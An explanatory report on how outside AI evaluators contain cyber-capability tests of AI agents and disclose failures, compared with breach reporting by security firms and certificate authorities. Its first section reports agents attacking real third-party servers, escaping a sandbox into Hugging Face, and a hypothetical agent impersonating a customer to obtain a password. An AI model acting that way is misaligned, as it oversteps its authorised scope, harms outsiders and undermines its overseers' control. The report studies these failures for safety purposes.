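# How third-party AI evaluators secure their tests and report their own failures

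## What outside testers of AI models do and what can go wrong

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model it did not develop, usually to learn whether the model could help someone mount a serious attack or could do damage on its own. Many of these tests take place before the public can use the model. Some test AI agents, which are models given tools and left to work through many steps on their own. In the summer of 2026 it came out that agents had acted against real people and companies during tests by two evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the contractor Irregular.

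### The kinds of evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a taxpayer-funded evaluator within the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. It depends on developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for access to their models, and a developer can withhold that access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep their September releases from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The administration dropped the request within three weeks, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

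METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit funded by donations from foundations, individuals and AISI, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no money from AI companies but does accept substantial free use of their models, so a developer that fell out with METR could make its work much harder by withdrawing that access.

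Irregular is a Tel Aviv contractor whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery, which also reports that investors put $80 million into Irregular in September 2025. Irregular's clients both pay it and give it the models it tests, and anything it publishes about a failed test is also news about a client's product.

Evaluators depend on what the developer gives them, no matter who pays for the work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which weakens their results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it runs thousands of simulations before a release, typically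 within 48 to 72 hours. Nobody can read thousands of long records in three days, so the deadline limits both how closely an evaluator can watch its own tests and how much it can learn from them.

### What an evaluator has to protect

A model under test normally runs on the developer's computers, and the evaluator connects to it with a secret key. Anyone who copies the key can use the model. A key stolen from an evaluator is worse than an ordinary stolen password because it may give access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

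Evaluators also hold confidential information. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) divides this into commercial facts about unreleased systems and knowledge of how to misuse a model or remove its safeguards. It adds that evaluators might produce a more dangerous system than the one they received, for instance through extra training.

A test task that leaks into a model's training data no longer measures much, because the model may have seen the answer. Evaluators therefore have to guard unpublished tasks from developers too, and AISI suggested guarantees that a developer would not log exchanges between the evaluator and the model.

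The last group at risk is people outside the test. The security measures that AISI described in 2024, such as strict access lists and regular attempts to break into its own systems, guard against intruders and leaks. They do little to protect outsiders if an agent attacks their servers from inside the test.

### How a cyber test works

Most of the trouble in 2026 arose in tests of hacking ability. A common task in these tests is capture the flag, in which the agent must break into a practice system and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag. The flag is the same text each time someone solves the challenge, so a program can check the answer (AISI, 2024). The easier tasks come from a contest for high-school students.

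Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. In one of Irregular's scenarios, the model acts as an assistant to a malicious employee at a medium-sized company. The model has to survey the company's systems, find private keys, extract data from a production database and try to avoid detection. AISI's newest range imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, and two OpenAI models have completed it, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

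The evaluator places the machine the agent works on in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. The model stays outside, on the developer's computers. It reads the task and replies with a command. A program called a scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and sends back the output, and this loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. The agent's basic tools are a command line, a Python interpreter and a way to edit files. For harder tasks, AISI has added the specialised software that human contestants use.

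The sandbox limits which connections an agent can make, and the prompt gives written instructions on what it may attack. These two sets of network rules can conflict. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that most of the company's tests have no internet connection and that the model is told this in the prompt. The argument for allowing internet access is realism, since real attackers look things up and download tools. Irregular maintains that some scenarios lose their point without it. AISI used to reason the same way about its ranges but has since tightened the rules, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

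A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Its transcript is the written record of the agent's commands, their results and, where available, the model's reasoning. Scoring can be as simple as checking for the flag, but on ranges, partial credit is more informative. AISI scores one simulated corporate attack by how many of its 32 steps the model completes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Irregular instead counts solved challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

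None of these scores shows what else the agent did. An agent that found the flag as intended could get the same score as one that attacked a stranger's website along the way. Someone has to read the transcript or the network logs, because the difference appears only there. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and pick out what to investigate.

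Monitoring cyber tests is hard because the permitted behaviour already resembles an attack. Irregular says that ordinary monitoring software flags most of what an agent legitimately does in such a test. It also says that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Because each release involves thousands of simulations, an evaluator should expect an occasional incident even at a rate somewhat below that ceiling.

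### Why the safeguards are off

Developers usually release their strongest models with cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous security requests. Evaluators often test with these filters off, because otherwise a low score could mean either that the model cannot carry out the attack or that the filter blocked the attempt. Anyone deciding whether the filter is good enough needs to know which. AISI argued in 2024 that evaluators need the ability to turn safeguards on and off, as well as access to a "helpful only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

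Switching off a model's classifiers does not remove its safety training. The Claude models in Anthropic's July 2026 report ran without classifiers but with their safety training in place, and some still attacked real systems. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these attacks. Testing without classifiers seems to me a sound way to measure models, but it leaves only the sandbox, the prompt and the monitoring to protect outsiders.

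Cyber tests also encourage risky behaviour in agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) observes that these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. An unsolvable task increases the risk, because an agent that cannot reach its target will often look for another way to finish.

### Three causes of containment failure

A containment failure occurs whenever an agent being tested affects people or systems outside the test. These failures have different causes and need different fixes.

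An agent escapes a sandbox only if it defeats a barrier meant to contain it. For example, an evaluator might run an agent in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, with no route to the internet. The agent would escape if it used a bug in the software that runs the virtual machine to take over the physical computer underneath and go online from there. In a real case that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evaluators can address this kind of failure with a stronger barrier or several barriers.

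Now suppose an engineer sets up the same test but forgets to remove a firewall rule from an earlier project that allows outside connections. According to the prompt, the agent has no internet access. The agent scans every address it can reach, finds a dental clinic's booking server, guesses a weak password and copies the patient list. It hasn't broken through any of the evaluator's barriers, because the connection was left open by mistake. Irregular's failures were of this type. Checking the connection before each run would catch the error, no matter how capable the agent is.

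In the remaining case, the evaluator deliberately gives the agent internet access so that it can download tools. The prompt names the practice network as the target but does not explain what the agent may do online. When the agent gets stuck, it emails the developer of a program that the practice network uses, poses as a customer and asks for a password. The technical setup works as planned. AISI's incident in July 2026 was of this kind. OpenAI (2026) notes that the prompt identified the networks in scope but did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* accordingly denies that a sandbox escape took place. Clearer limits would help, but an agent may ignore a written limit, so monitoring that can stop a run would also help.

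Knowing what caused a containment failure is not enough to judge how badly the agent behaved. An agent that uses an open connection may mistake a real server for a practice one, or it may carry on despite plenty of evidence that the server is real. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

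### Who needs a report, and how soon

The developer needs to hear about a containment failure so that it can stop tests of the same model elsewhere and study why the model acted as it did. The affected party, the dental clinic in the example, needs to change its passwords and find out what the agent took. It may have no other way of learning about the intrusion. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions.

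Authorities such as regulators and national cybersecurity agencies can help victims and compare cases. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) says the agency uses incident reports to assist organisations and identify trends. Authorities may also have laws to enforce. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* raises possible questions under computer misuse and data protection law, and adds that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators.

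Public disclosure of a failure lets other evaluators and developers check whether they have the same problem. Anthropic began searching its transcripts in response to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, two days after it was published. The search revealed Irregular's open connection. A self-disclosure is an organisation's public report of its own failure. The term excludes reports by a client, a victim or the press, even if the organisation later confirms them.

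How quickly each audience hears is easiest to measure with dates. Take the dental clinic again, with an invented timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent enters the clinic's server |
| 24 March | An engineer reading transcripts discovers the intrusion |
| 25 March | The evaluator tells the developer |
| 31 March | The evaluator tells the clinic |
| 2 April | The evaluator tells the data protection regulator |
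| 5 May | The evaluator publishes a report |

The detection lag runs from the first event to its discovery, here 21 days. The notification lag runs from discovery to telling those affected. Here it was seven days, because telling the developer on 25 March did not help the clinic. The publication lag runs from discovery to telling the public, here 42 days. An evaluator could truthfully say that it warned the clinic within a week of discovery, but by then the clinic's weak password had remained exposed for 28 days after the break-in.

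These figures can change after publication. In July 2026 Anthropic dated its earliest incidents to April, but in August it found one from January in transcripts that its first search had missed, which lengthened the detection lag by months. Anthropic also later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models believed, and that its analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. A short publication lag is therefore better evidence of openness than of accuracy, and early reports need later corrections.

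## How security firms reported their own breaches and errors, 2011 to 2024

Security firms had to decide how to report their own failures long before AI evaluators did, and their industry's customs were little help. The best-known custom, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, deals with flaws in other people's products. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from researchers to makers, normally allows 45. The deadline pressures the maker because the researcher will usually publish even if the fix isn't ready.

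This custom does not require a firm to report that intruders broke into its own network, or that its staff attacked something without permission. Often nobody outside the firm knows enough to set a deadline. Securities law, data protection law or a contract may require a report, but the firm still largely decides how much to say and when.

### RSA: a warning without the details

RSA, then the security division of the storage company EMC, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new code about once a minute. An employee logs in by entering the code and a PIN. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number, so anyone who obtains that number can calculate them too.

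On 17 March 2011, RSA told customers in an open letter that attackers had extracted "certain information" from its systems, some of it related to SecurID. RSA said it was confident that this information did not allow a "successful direct attack" on SecurID customers, but warned that it could weaken the product's protection as part of a broader attack. In the letter, RSA did not say what the attackers took, whether it included SecurID's secret numbers, or how many customers were at risk. It also did not say when the attack happened, only that it had noticed it "recently".

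RSA urged customers to act immediately in a note sent directly to them, *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*. Most of its nine general recommendations were standard security practice, such as enforcing strong passwords, installing the latest patches and reminding staff about suspicious emails. Product-specific advice was in separate customer guides. Customers could not tell from the note whether to change every PIN, order new tokens or do nothing unusual. EMC (2011) attached the letter and the note to a filing with the US securities regulator and said it did not expect a material effect on its financial results.

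RSA released more information over the next few months. Carr (2011), in *Breach of Trust*, reviewed five of its statements and criticised how they addressed what the attackers took, how much they took, and who was affected. Securosis, in *RSA Releases (Almost) More Information*, credited RSA with giving more specific protective steps in a later update, but thought the company had only partly explained how the theft affected SecurID.

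According to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011), RSA confirmed on 2 June that attackers had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, wrote to customers again on 6 June (the date is from eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, 2011) and offered replacement tokens, but only to certain kinds of customer. The first letter had allowed for a "broader attack", so it was not false, but the offer of new tokens, which some customers needed, came 81 days later.

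In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Coviello (2011) apologised for the "inconvenience and anxiety" caused by the attack on RSA. He knew of only one case in which the stolen information had played a part in another attack, and the target had reported that attack as unsuccessful. He also said that RSA could disclose the breach quickly because it had caught the intruders in the act. His account doesn't say when RSA discovered the breach, so readers can't use it to check how quickly the company disclosed it.

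### FireEye: stolen tools and the means to detect them

FireEye investigated break-ins for other companies and had a red team, specialists who test a client's defences by imitating attackers. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the company found that the employee had not registered the phone. More than 100 FireEye staff then investigated.

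FireEye (2020) reported on 8 December that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen its red team's tools. It did not yet know how the attacker had got in. The tools ranged from simple scripts to whole frameworks for running an attack, and none contained a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw unknown to the product's maker. FireEye also released countermeasures, mainly rules that let common security programs recognise the stolen tools, and a list of known flaws to patch. Anyone could download them, including competitors' customers. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 300 countermeasures at the time, and Mandia later gave the figure as more than 500. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, directed readers to them the same day in an alert, *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020).

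FireEye did not publish the tools or name the country it suspected. After the announcement, its investigators examined their own copy of Orion, SolarWinds' network management product, and found malicious code planted in its updates. Mandia says that FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the code on 13 December. FireEye waited one day instead of the 45 or 90 days used in coordinated disclosure, even though the compromised product belonged to another company. Spies were already using the planted code, and a longer wait would have left their victims unaware of it.

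### MITRE: a late discovery and a full chronology

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that many security teams use. On 19 April 2024 it disclosed that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into NERVE, its unclassified network for research and prototyping, through two zero-day flaws in a remote-access product from Ivanti. By then MITRE had taken NERVE offline, contacted the authorities and notified affected parties, but it was still working out what information the breach involved (MITRE, 2024).

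Technical accounts followed on 3 May and 22 May. The first, as summarised in SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack*, dated the earliest evidence of the intrusion to 31 December 2023, correcting MITRE's original date of early January. The hackers controlled the virtual machines by 5 January and took data out on 19 January, but MITRE did not discover them until April. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describes how the intruders hid their own virtual machines from MITRE's management software. It lists the commands that expose such machines and includes two scripts that automate the search, one from MITRE and one from the security firm CrowdStrike.

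MITRE was also frank about its own mistake. Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* quotes MITRE's explanation that it had followed advice from Ivanti and the government but had not noticed the intruders moving into its virtual machines. MITRE wrote that its precautions "were clearly insufficient". This is more useful to other Ivanti customers than a general statement about sophisticated enemies, because many of them had followed the same advice and might have thought they were safe. MITRE was less open about the loss. Its closing statement lists the groups it informed, including its government sponsors, law enforcement and its employees, but not what the hackers took.

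### Coalfire: testers in a disputed building

Of the four cases, Coalfire's is the most like an AI test that reaches the wrong target, because it involved no outside attacker and the firm's own testers went somewhere that others said they had no right to be.

Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado security firm, to test its defences, and the administration's head of information technology signed the contract on 28 May 2019. One night that September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse, where the sheriff arrested them. Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) dates this to 11 September, but Hanson's *Courthouse break-ins appear part of Iowa security contract* (2019) puts it just after midnight on 10 September. KrebsOnSecurity reported that prosecutors charged both men with burglary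 and that a court set bail at $100,000.

In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a client's systems or buildings to find weaknesses. This is legal only because the client consents. The scope document records that consent and lists the systems and buildings the testers may attack, and usually the methods and hours. Written rules of engagement cover how the testers should behave, for instance when they meet something unexpected. SecureWorld quotes advice to reread these documents when in doubt and to ask for clarification or a change. Testers who enter buildings normally also carry a letter with the phone numbers of people at the client who can vouch for them at any hour. In a network test, the equivalent precaution is to check before starting that every address on the list belongs to the client, since one wrong digit can direct the attack at someone else's systems.

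Coalfire's contract gave its testers permission to enter courthouses physically, according to Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse Were Hired to Conduct Security* (2019). The testers also had a contact, who answered when needed. OODA Loop reports that a state official told the sheriff to release the two men. The sheriff refused because, in his view, the courthouse belonged to the taxpayers of Dallas County and the state had no right to authorize a break-in there.

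A county official's signature on the contract might have prevented that dispute, which nobody could have settled by phone in the middle of the night. Telling the local police about the test in advance, which nobody did, would have helped too. But the testers told deputies that they were checking the alarm and how fast the police responded, according to the Associated Press (2019), and officers who expect a break-in don't respond normally. The usual compromise is to tell one senior officer and nobody on patrol.

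The arrests, rather than a report by Coalfire, revealed what had happened. The state first said it had hired the firm to test electronic access to court records, not to force its way into a building. It then released the contract, which refers to a "physical penetration test target". The same day, Coalfire and the court administration issued nearly identical statements saying they had interpreted the scope differently. In its statement, carried by KJAN (2019), Coalfire said the two sides had "believed they were in agreement" about the physical tests until events showed otherwise. The statements do not identify which words misled which side, and another testing firm could learn more from the contract.

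On 29 October prosecutors reduced the charges to criminal trespass. In *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*, McAndrew (2019) called the situation "completely ridiculous" and promised to fight until prosecutors dropped all the charges. They dropped them on 30 January 2020, 141 days after the date Coalfire gives for the arrests. CyberScoop's *The long-lasting consequences of Coalfire's Iowa pentest fiasco* reported later that year that the two testers were still angry.

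### What other organisations could use

The three firms that suffered break-ins differ in how much anyone can work out from their own dates.

| Firm | First intrusion | Discovery | First public report | Detection lag | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | No date given | "Recently" | 17 March 2011 | Unknown | Unknown |
| FireEye | Late 2020 | Late November 2020 | 8 December 2020 | Unknown | One to three weeks |
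| MITRE | 31 December 2023 | April 2024 | 19 April 2024 | 92 to 110 days | 18 days at most |

The table gives a detection lag only for MITRE, because MITRE published the dates. The lag is embarrassing, but a reader who compared the firms on known lags alone would penalize MITRE for its openness and overlook RSA. Other Ivanti customers could also use the dates to search their own records for the same weeks.

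FireEye's report was probably the most useful on the day it appeared, because a hospital or a bank could load its detection rules right away without knowing who the attackers were or how they had got in. MITRE's scripts served the same purpose, though they came a month after its first announcement. RSA's letter created urgency, but most of the accompanying advice was too general to act on.

The comparison is a little unfair to RSA. FireEye had lost tools that used well-known methods, many of which it had already released to the public, and it could protect people by publishing free rules for detecting them. RSA had lost information about a product its customers relied on. If the secret numbers had been stolen, admitting it would have led many customers to demand new tokens at once. RSA may also have worried that details would help other attackers, but the thieves already knew what they had,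 so withholding the details mainly left RSA's customers uninformed.

### Does candour protect a firm's reputation?

People in the security industry often say that a firm does better by being open about a breach, and FireEye is an example. Fortune (2020) reported that its shares fell by as much as 9.8% on news of its breach. Two months later, FireEye announced record quarterly revenue of $248 million, up 5% from a year earlier, and Cybersecurity Dive described widespread praise from Wall Street.

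Those figures are weak evidence. The quarter ended on 31 December, so only 23 days of it came after the disclosure. FireEye had also just uncovered one of the largest espionage campaigns in years, which was good publicity for a company that investigates break-ins. The praise may have been more for that discovery than for its openness about the theft.

RSA's results suggest the opposite, if they suggest anything. EMC (2011) reported that RSA's revenue grew by 13% in the second quarter of 2011, the first full quarter after RSA's uninformative letter. EMC also expected an "RSA special charge", almost certainly for the breach, to reduce its net income for the year by about $56 million, a modest amount next to an expected net income of more than $2.4 billion. Customers who had built their logins around SecurID could not easily leave, whatever they thought of the letter. MITRE and Coalfire add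 little evidence, because MITRE depends more on government sponsors than on a market, and the arrests left Coalfire no choice about disclosure.

A larger problem is that the examples include only cases that became well known. They leave out any firm that hid a breach and kept its customers, and any small firm that confessed, lost its clients and closed without much notice. In MITRE's announcement, its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said that over 1,700 organisations had been compromised through the Ivanti product. SecurityWeek's account of the MITRE breach names one other victim, CISA. Nobody can tell whether firms benefited from being open without knowing what happened to the majority that stayed quiet.

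A firm that stays silent about a breach still risks exposure, because outsiders often know about it too. Coviello cited a 2011 study by the telecoms company Verizon in which outsiders, such as the police or a customer, had told the victim about the breach in 86% of cases. But this sample is biased too, since it contains only breaches that somebody eventually found.

Mandia, whose company had been unusually open, told Congress that fear of lawsuits, lost shareholder value and bad publicity makes organisations reluctant to share what they know. He proposed confidential reporting, modelled on a US aviation scheme that lets pilots and others report safety incidents without fear of punishment. Such a scheme could warn other potential victims quickly, but clients and the public would still not learn which firm had failed. Compulsory public reporting, which certificate authorities (the companies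 that vouch for the identity of websites) came to accept, also includes firms that would rather have kept quiet, so it gives a more representative sample.

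## How certification bodies came to report their own failures, 2011 to 2025

A certificate authority (CA) vouches for the identity of websites. When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser must check that the computer answering belongs to the bank and not to someone who has intercepted the connection. The bank's computer proves this with a certificate, a file that ties the bank's web address to an encryption key and carries a CA's digital signature. Before signing, the CA should check that the applicant controls the address. The browser accepts the signature if it leads back to a CA in its root store, a list of trusted CAs supplied with the browser or operating system.

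Browsers normally accept a certificate for any address from any CA in the root store. Even if a bank chooses its CA carefully, an intruder who takes over a different CA can issue a certificate in the bank's name, and browsers will accept it. The security of everyone who uses the web therefore depends on the weakest CA in the root store.

### DigiNotar and Comodo, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included notaries and the Dutch government. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traced an intruder's entry into DigiNotar's outer web servers to 17 June 2011. The intruder reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but did not think its list was complete.

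DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, 32 days after it began, and only because staff had repaired a routine test that had stopped working. The test checked issued certificates against the company's office records and found that they did not match. DigiNotar revoked (declared invalid) the rogue certificates it knew of and hired a security firm. By the end of July its staff believed they had contained the problem. The company did not warn the public or the browser makers.

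DigiNotar had missed a certificate that was valid for every address ending in google.com. In August somebody used it to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran, possibly including their passwords and email. Browsers can check with a certificate authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's records showed such checks on the Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT considered this count a very rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers don't make these checks.

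On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum about a warning in his Chrome browser. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, so it rejected one that would have passed the standard checks. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 40 days before the public learned of it from others.

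Fox-IT began its investigation on 30 August and found that the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers. DigiNotar kept its logs on those same servers, and the intruder had tampered with them, so a lack of suspicious entries could not rule out misuse, and nobody could be sure which of the company's certificates were genuine. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not yet done so followed. Two days later the government published an interim report, Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, and DigiNotar formally reported the intrusion to the police. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

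If DigiNotar had told the browser makers in July, they could have blocked its certificates before the August attack. But given the state of its logs, an honest report might well have ended the business anyway, so its owners had a reason to stay quiet. The risk fell on Gmail users who had never dealt with the company.

Comodo, a much larger CA, had been breached that March. An intruder used a Comodo partner's account to obtain nine certificates for well-known sites, including Google's and Yahoo's. Comodo revoked them within hours, warned the browser makers and published an account eight days later. It remained in the root stores. Fox-IT later found a signature on a DigiNotar server that investigators had also seen after the Comodo breach, so the same person may have attacked both.

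Comodo survived only partly because of its speed. It knew exactly which nine certificates to block, whereas DigiNotar could not list all of its fraudulent certificates. Comodo also had little chance of keeping the matter secret, because an independent researcher had noticed the browser makers adding the certificates to their block lists.

### Public reports as a condition of trust

Two later changes made it harder for a certificate authority to stay silent about a failure, as DigiNotar had. One was a technical system, Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed to record new certificates in public logs that nobody can edit undetected. Chrome has required it since 2018, so a company can now search the logs for certificates that somebody else has obtained in its name.

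Browser makers also changed the terms on which they admit CAs. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each run a root programme, which decides which CAs enter and leave the company's root store. A CA has to follow the Baseline Requirements, technical rules that CAs and browser makers agree in an industry group called the CA/Browser Forum. It also has to pass regular audits and report its own failures in public. The reports go into Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, where each incident has its own ticket and anyone can ask the CA questions.

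The Common CA Database (CCADB), a record of CAs shared by several root programmes, introduced joint reporting rules in February 2023. Google aligned its own format and deadlines with them in January 2024, according to the change history in its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6*. The CCADB's committee rewrote the rules in March 2025. The deadlines below are from the current version, CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026).

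| What happens | What the CA must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The CA becomes aware of an incident | Publish at least a preliminary report giving the known impact and whether the problem is contained | 72 hours |
| The CA has made its first disclosure | Publish the full report | 14 days |
| Somebody asks a question | Reply, if only to say when a full answer will come | 7 days |
| A promised fix changes, finishes or slips | Update the ticket | 3 days |

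An incident is any breach of the industry's rules, a root programme's policy or the CA's own published policies, whether or not it harmed anyone. Under these rules, DigiNotar would have had until 22 July 2011 to report. A CA can report a security-sensitive incident confidentially, but must report it publicly once it has dealt with the risk.

The timeline in a full report must start with the software or policy changes that led to the failure. It must show when the failure began, when the certificate authority (CA) noticed it and when it ended. The CA also gives the number of affected certificates, both in total and still valid, and says whether it stopped issuing new ones and why. It must publish the data that outsiders need to identify the affected certificates. If its first account of the impact was wrong, the CA has to correct it and explain the mistake.

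The section on root causes covers each contributing factor and how it escaped notice. The CA must also list similar incidents from at least the past two years, including those at other CAs. It describes under "Where we got lucky?" anything that limited the damage but cannot be counted on next time. Each promised fix, or action item, must address a specific cause and have a due date, a status and a way to judge whether it worked, preferably one the public can check. RSA's 2011 letter, which omitted when the attack happened and what the attackers took, would have failed most of these requirements.

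Auditors also check how CAs report incidents. Under the database's general policy (CCADB, 2026), a CA's audit statements are public and must list every incident from the audit period. Auditors should indicate whether the CA described each one fairly. If they find a problem that the CA has not reported, the CA has 72 hours to disclose it.

Not every CA welcomed the 2025 revision. Dickson (2024) asked for comments in *Further Improving the CCADB Incident Reporting Guidelines*. Sandy Balzer of the Swiss CA SwissSign objected that more demanding first reports would slow reporting down, and cited aviation as an industry where simpler reporting had encouraged people to report sooner. She also feared that lawyers would start writing the reports, because detailed statements are easier to take out of context. Mike Shaver, another participant, replied that aviation's follow-up investigations and checks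 on remedies were an argument for more rigour. Balzer then suggested that experts review incidents before the reports become public, as they do in aviation. The final rules partly address her concern about speed, since a preliminary report needs only a few fields, but they don't prevent lawyers from writing the reports.

The system also depends on people reading the reports. Mozilla (2025) listed improvements it still had to make, including responding faster to new tickets, asking CAs more follow-up questions, and stepping in more often when their answers were ambiguous or speculative.

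### A routine report: Let's Encrypt in 2020

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority (CA) that issues free certificates automatically. In 2020 it reported a bug in how it checked CAA records, which let the owner of a web address specify which CAs may issue certificates for it. Let's Encrypt accepted an applicant's proof of control over an address for 30 days, but it had to check the CAA record again if more than eight hours had passed. When a certificate covered several addresses that needed a second check, the software checked one of them several times instead of checking each one, as an engineer explained in SC Magazine's *Bug prompts Let's Encrypt to revoke over 3M TLS certificates*.

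Suppose a web designer proves control of ten clients' addresses on Monday. On Wednesday one client, who has hired someone else, publishes a record that bars Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates for its address. On Friday the designer requests a single certificate covering all ten addresses. The software checks a different client's address ten times, misses the new record and issues the certificate. This could let the designer impersonate the former client's site. A stranger could not have used the bug to obtain a certificate, because it only helped someone who had recently controlled the address.

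The Let's Encrypt bug dated from 25 July 2019. A member of the organisation's online community reported a problem on 18 February 2020. Let's Encrypt identified and fixed the bug on 29 February, 219 days after it began, and disclosed it publicly within hours. Let's Encrypt (2020) counted 3,048,289 affected certificates, about 2.6% of those active, according to its Bugzilla ticket.

The Baseline Requirements gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke the affected certificates. Its *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) announced that revocation would begin at 20:00 UTC on 4 March, seven hours before the deadline, and urged website owners to replace their certificates before then. Many did not, and revoking all the affected certificates would have made their visitors' browsers show security warnings. Let's Encrypt decided against full revocation because of the disruption, according to Böck's *The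 Let's Encrypt Certificate Authority Authorization incident* (2020).

That decision broke the five-day rule, so it needed a separate public ticket. The ticket's title first described a request for an exemption from revocation but later changed to "Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug". The new title was more accurate, since many of the certificates were still valid when the deadline passed. Today a CA in this position has to justify the delay in a separate report and post updated counts at least weekly until it has revoked the remaining certificates.

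Let's Encrypt stayed in the root stores. It had fixed the bug before announcing it, and the certificates it did not revoke posed little danger. Failures like this have also become more typical. Mozilla (2026) observed that incidents used to come from slips in manual procedures and now come more often from how CAs design or configure their automated systems.

### Entrust: how a CA lost trust through its responses

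Entrust, a US security company, lost the trust of Chrome and Firefox in 2024 without a known break-in. The trouble began that March, when Ryan Dickson, who later presented the revised reporting rules, told Entrust that some of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. The fault affected about 26,668 certificates.

Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), the company argued that the missing link had no effect on security and that revocation would hurt its customers. It also proposed changing the rule. It relented after strong criticism, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of the certificates, all of which should have been revoked within five days. Let's Encrypt had also missed its deadline, but it had not knowingly kept issuing faulty certificates.

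Some of Entrust's reports were also late. Entrust took about 43 hours to send a preliminary report to the person who raised the first problem, although the rules allowed 24. It missed the 72-hour deadline for another incident and said it had been busy with the others.

In May Mozilla wrote that the incidents had been "relatively minor initially" but that Entrust's poor response had made them much worse. Entrust had promised in 2020, after similar failures, to revoke certificates on time and to explain its obligations to customers. Mozilla demanded a full report by 7 June. Entrust delivered one, and readers on Mozilla's public mailing list went through it line by line. One pointed out that Entrust had marked an item about a new "change control board" as complete without describing what the board would decide or how anyone could judge its work. The reader also noted that Entrust planned to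 start educating customers about revocation by the end of July 2024, four years after it had promised to inform them.

On 27 June Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments by Entrust. Chrome would reject certificates Entrust issued from 12 November, a date Google settled on in September. On 31 July Wilson (2024) announced in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Firefox would reject those issued after 30 November. He found Entrust's new commitments "not meaningfully different" from those it had already broken. Entrust said it was disappointed and arranged for another CA, SSL.com, to issue certificates to applicants that Entrust had vetted. In January 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, which had grown out of Comodo's certificate business.

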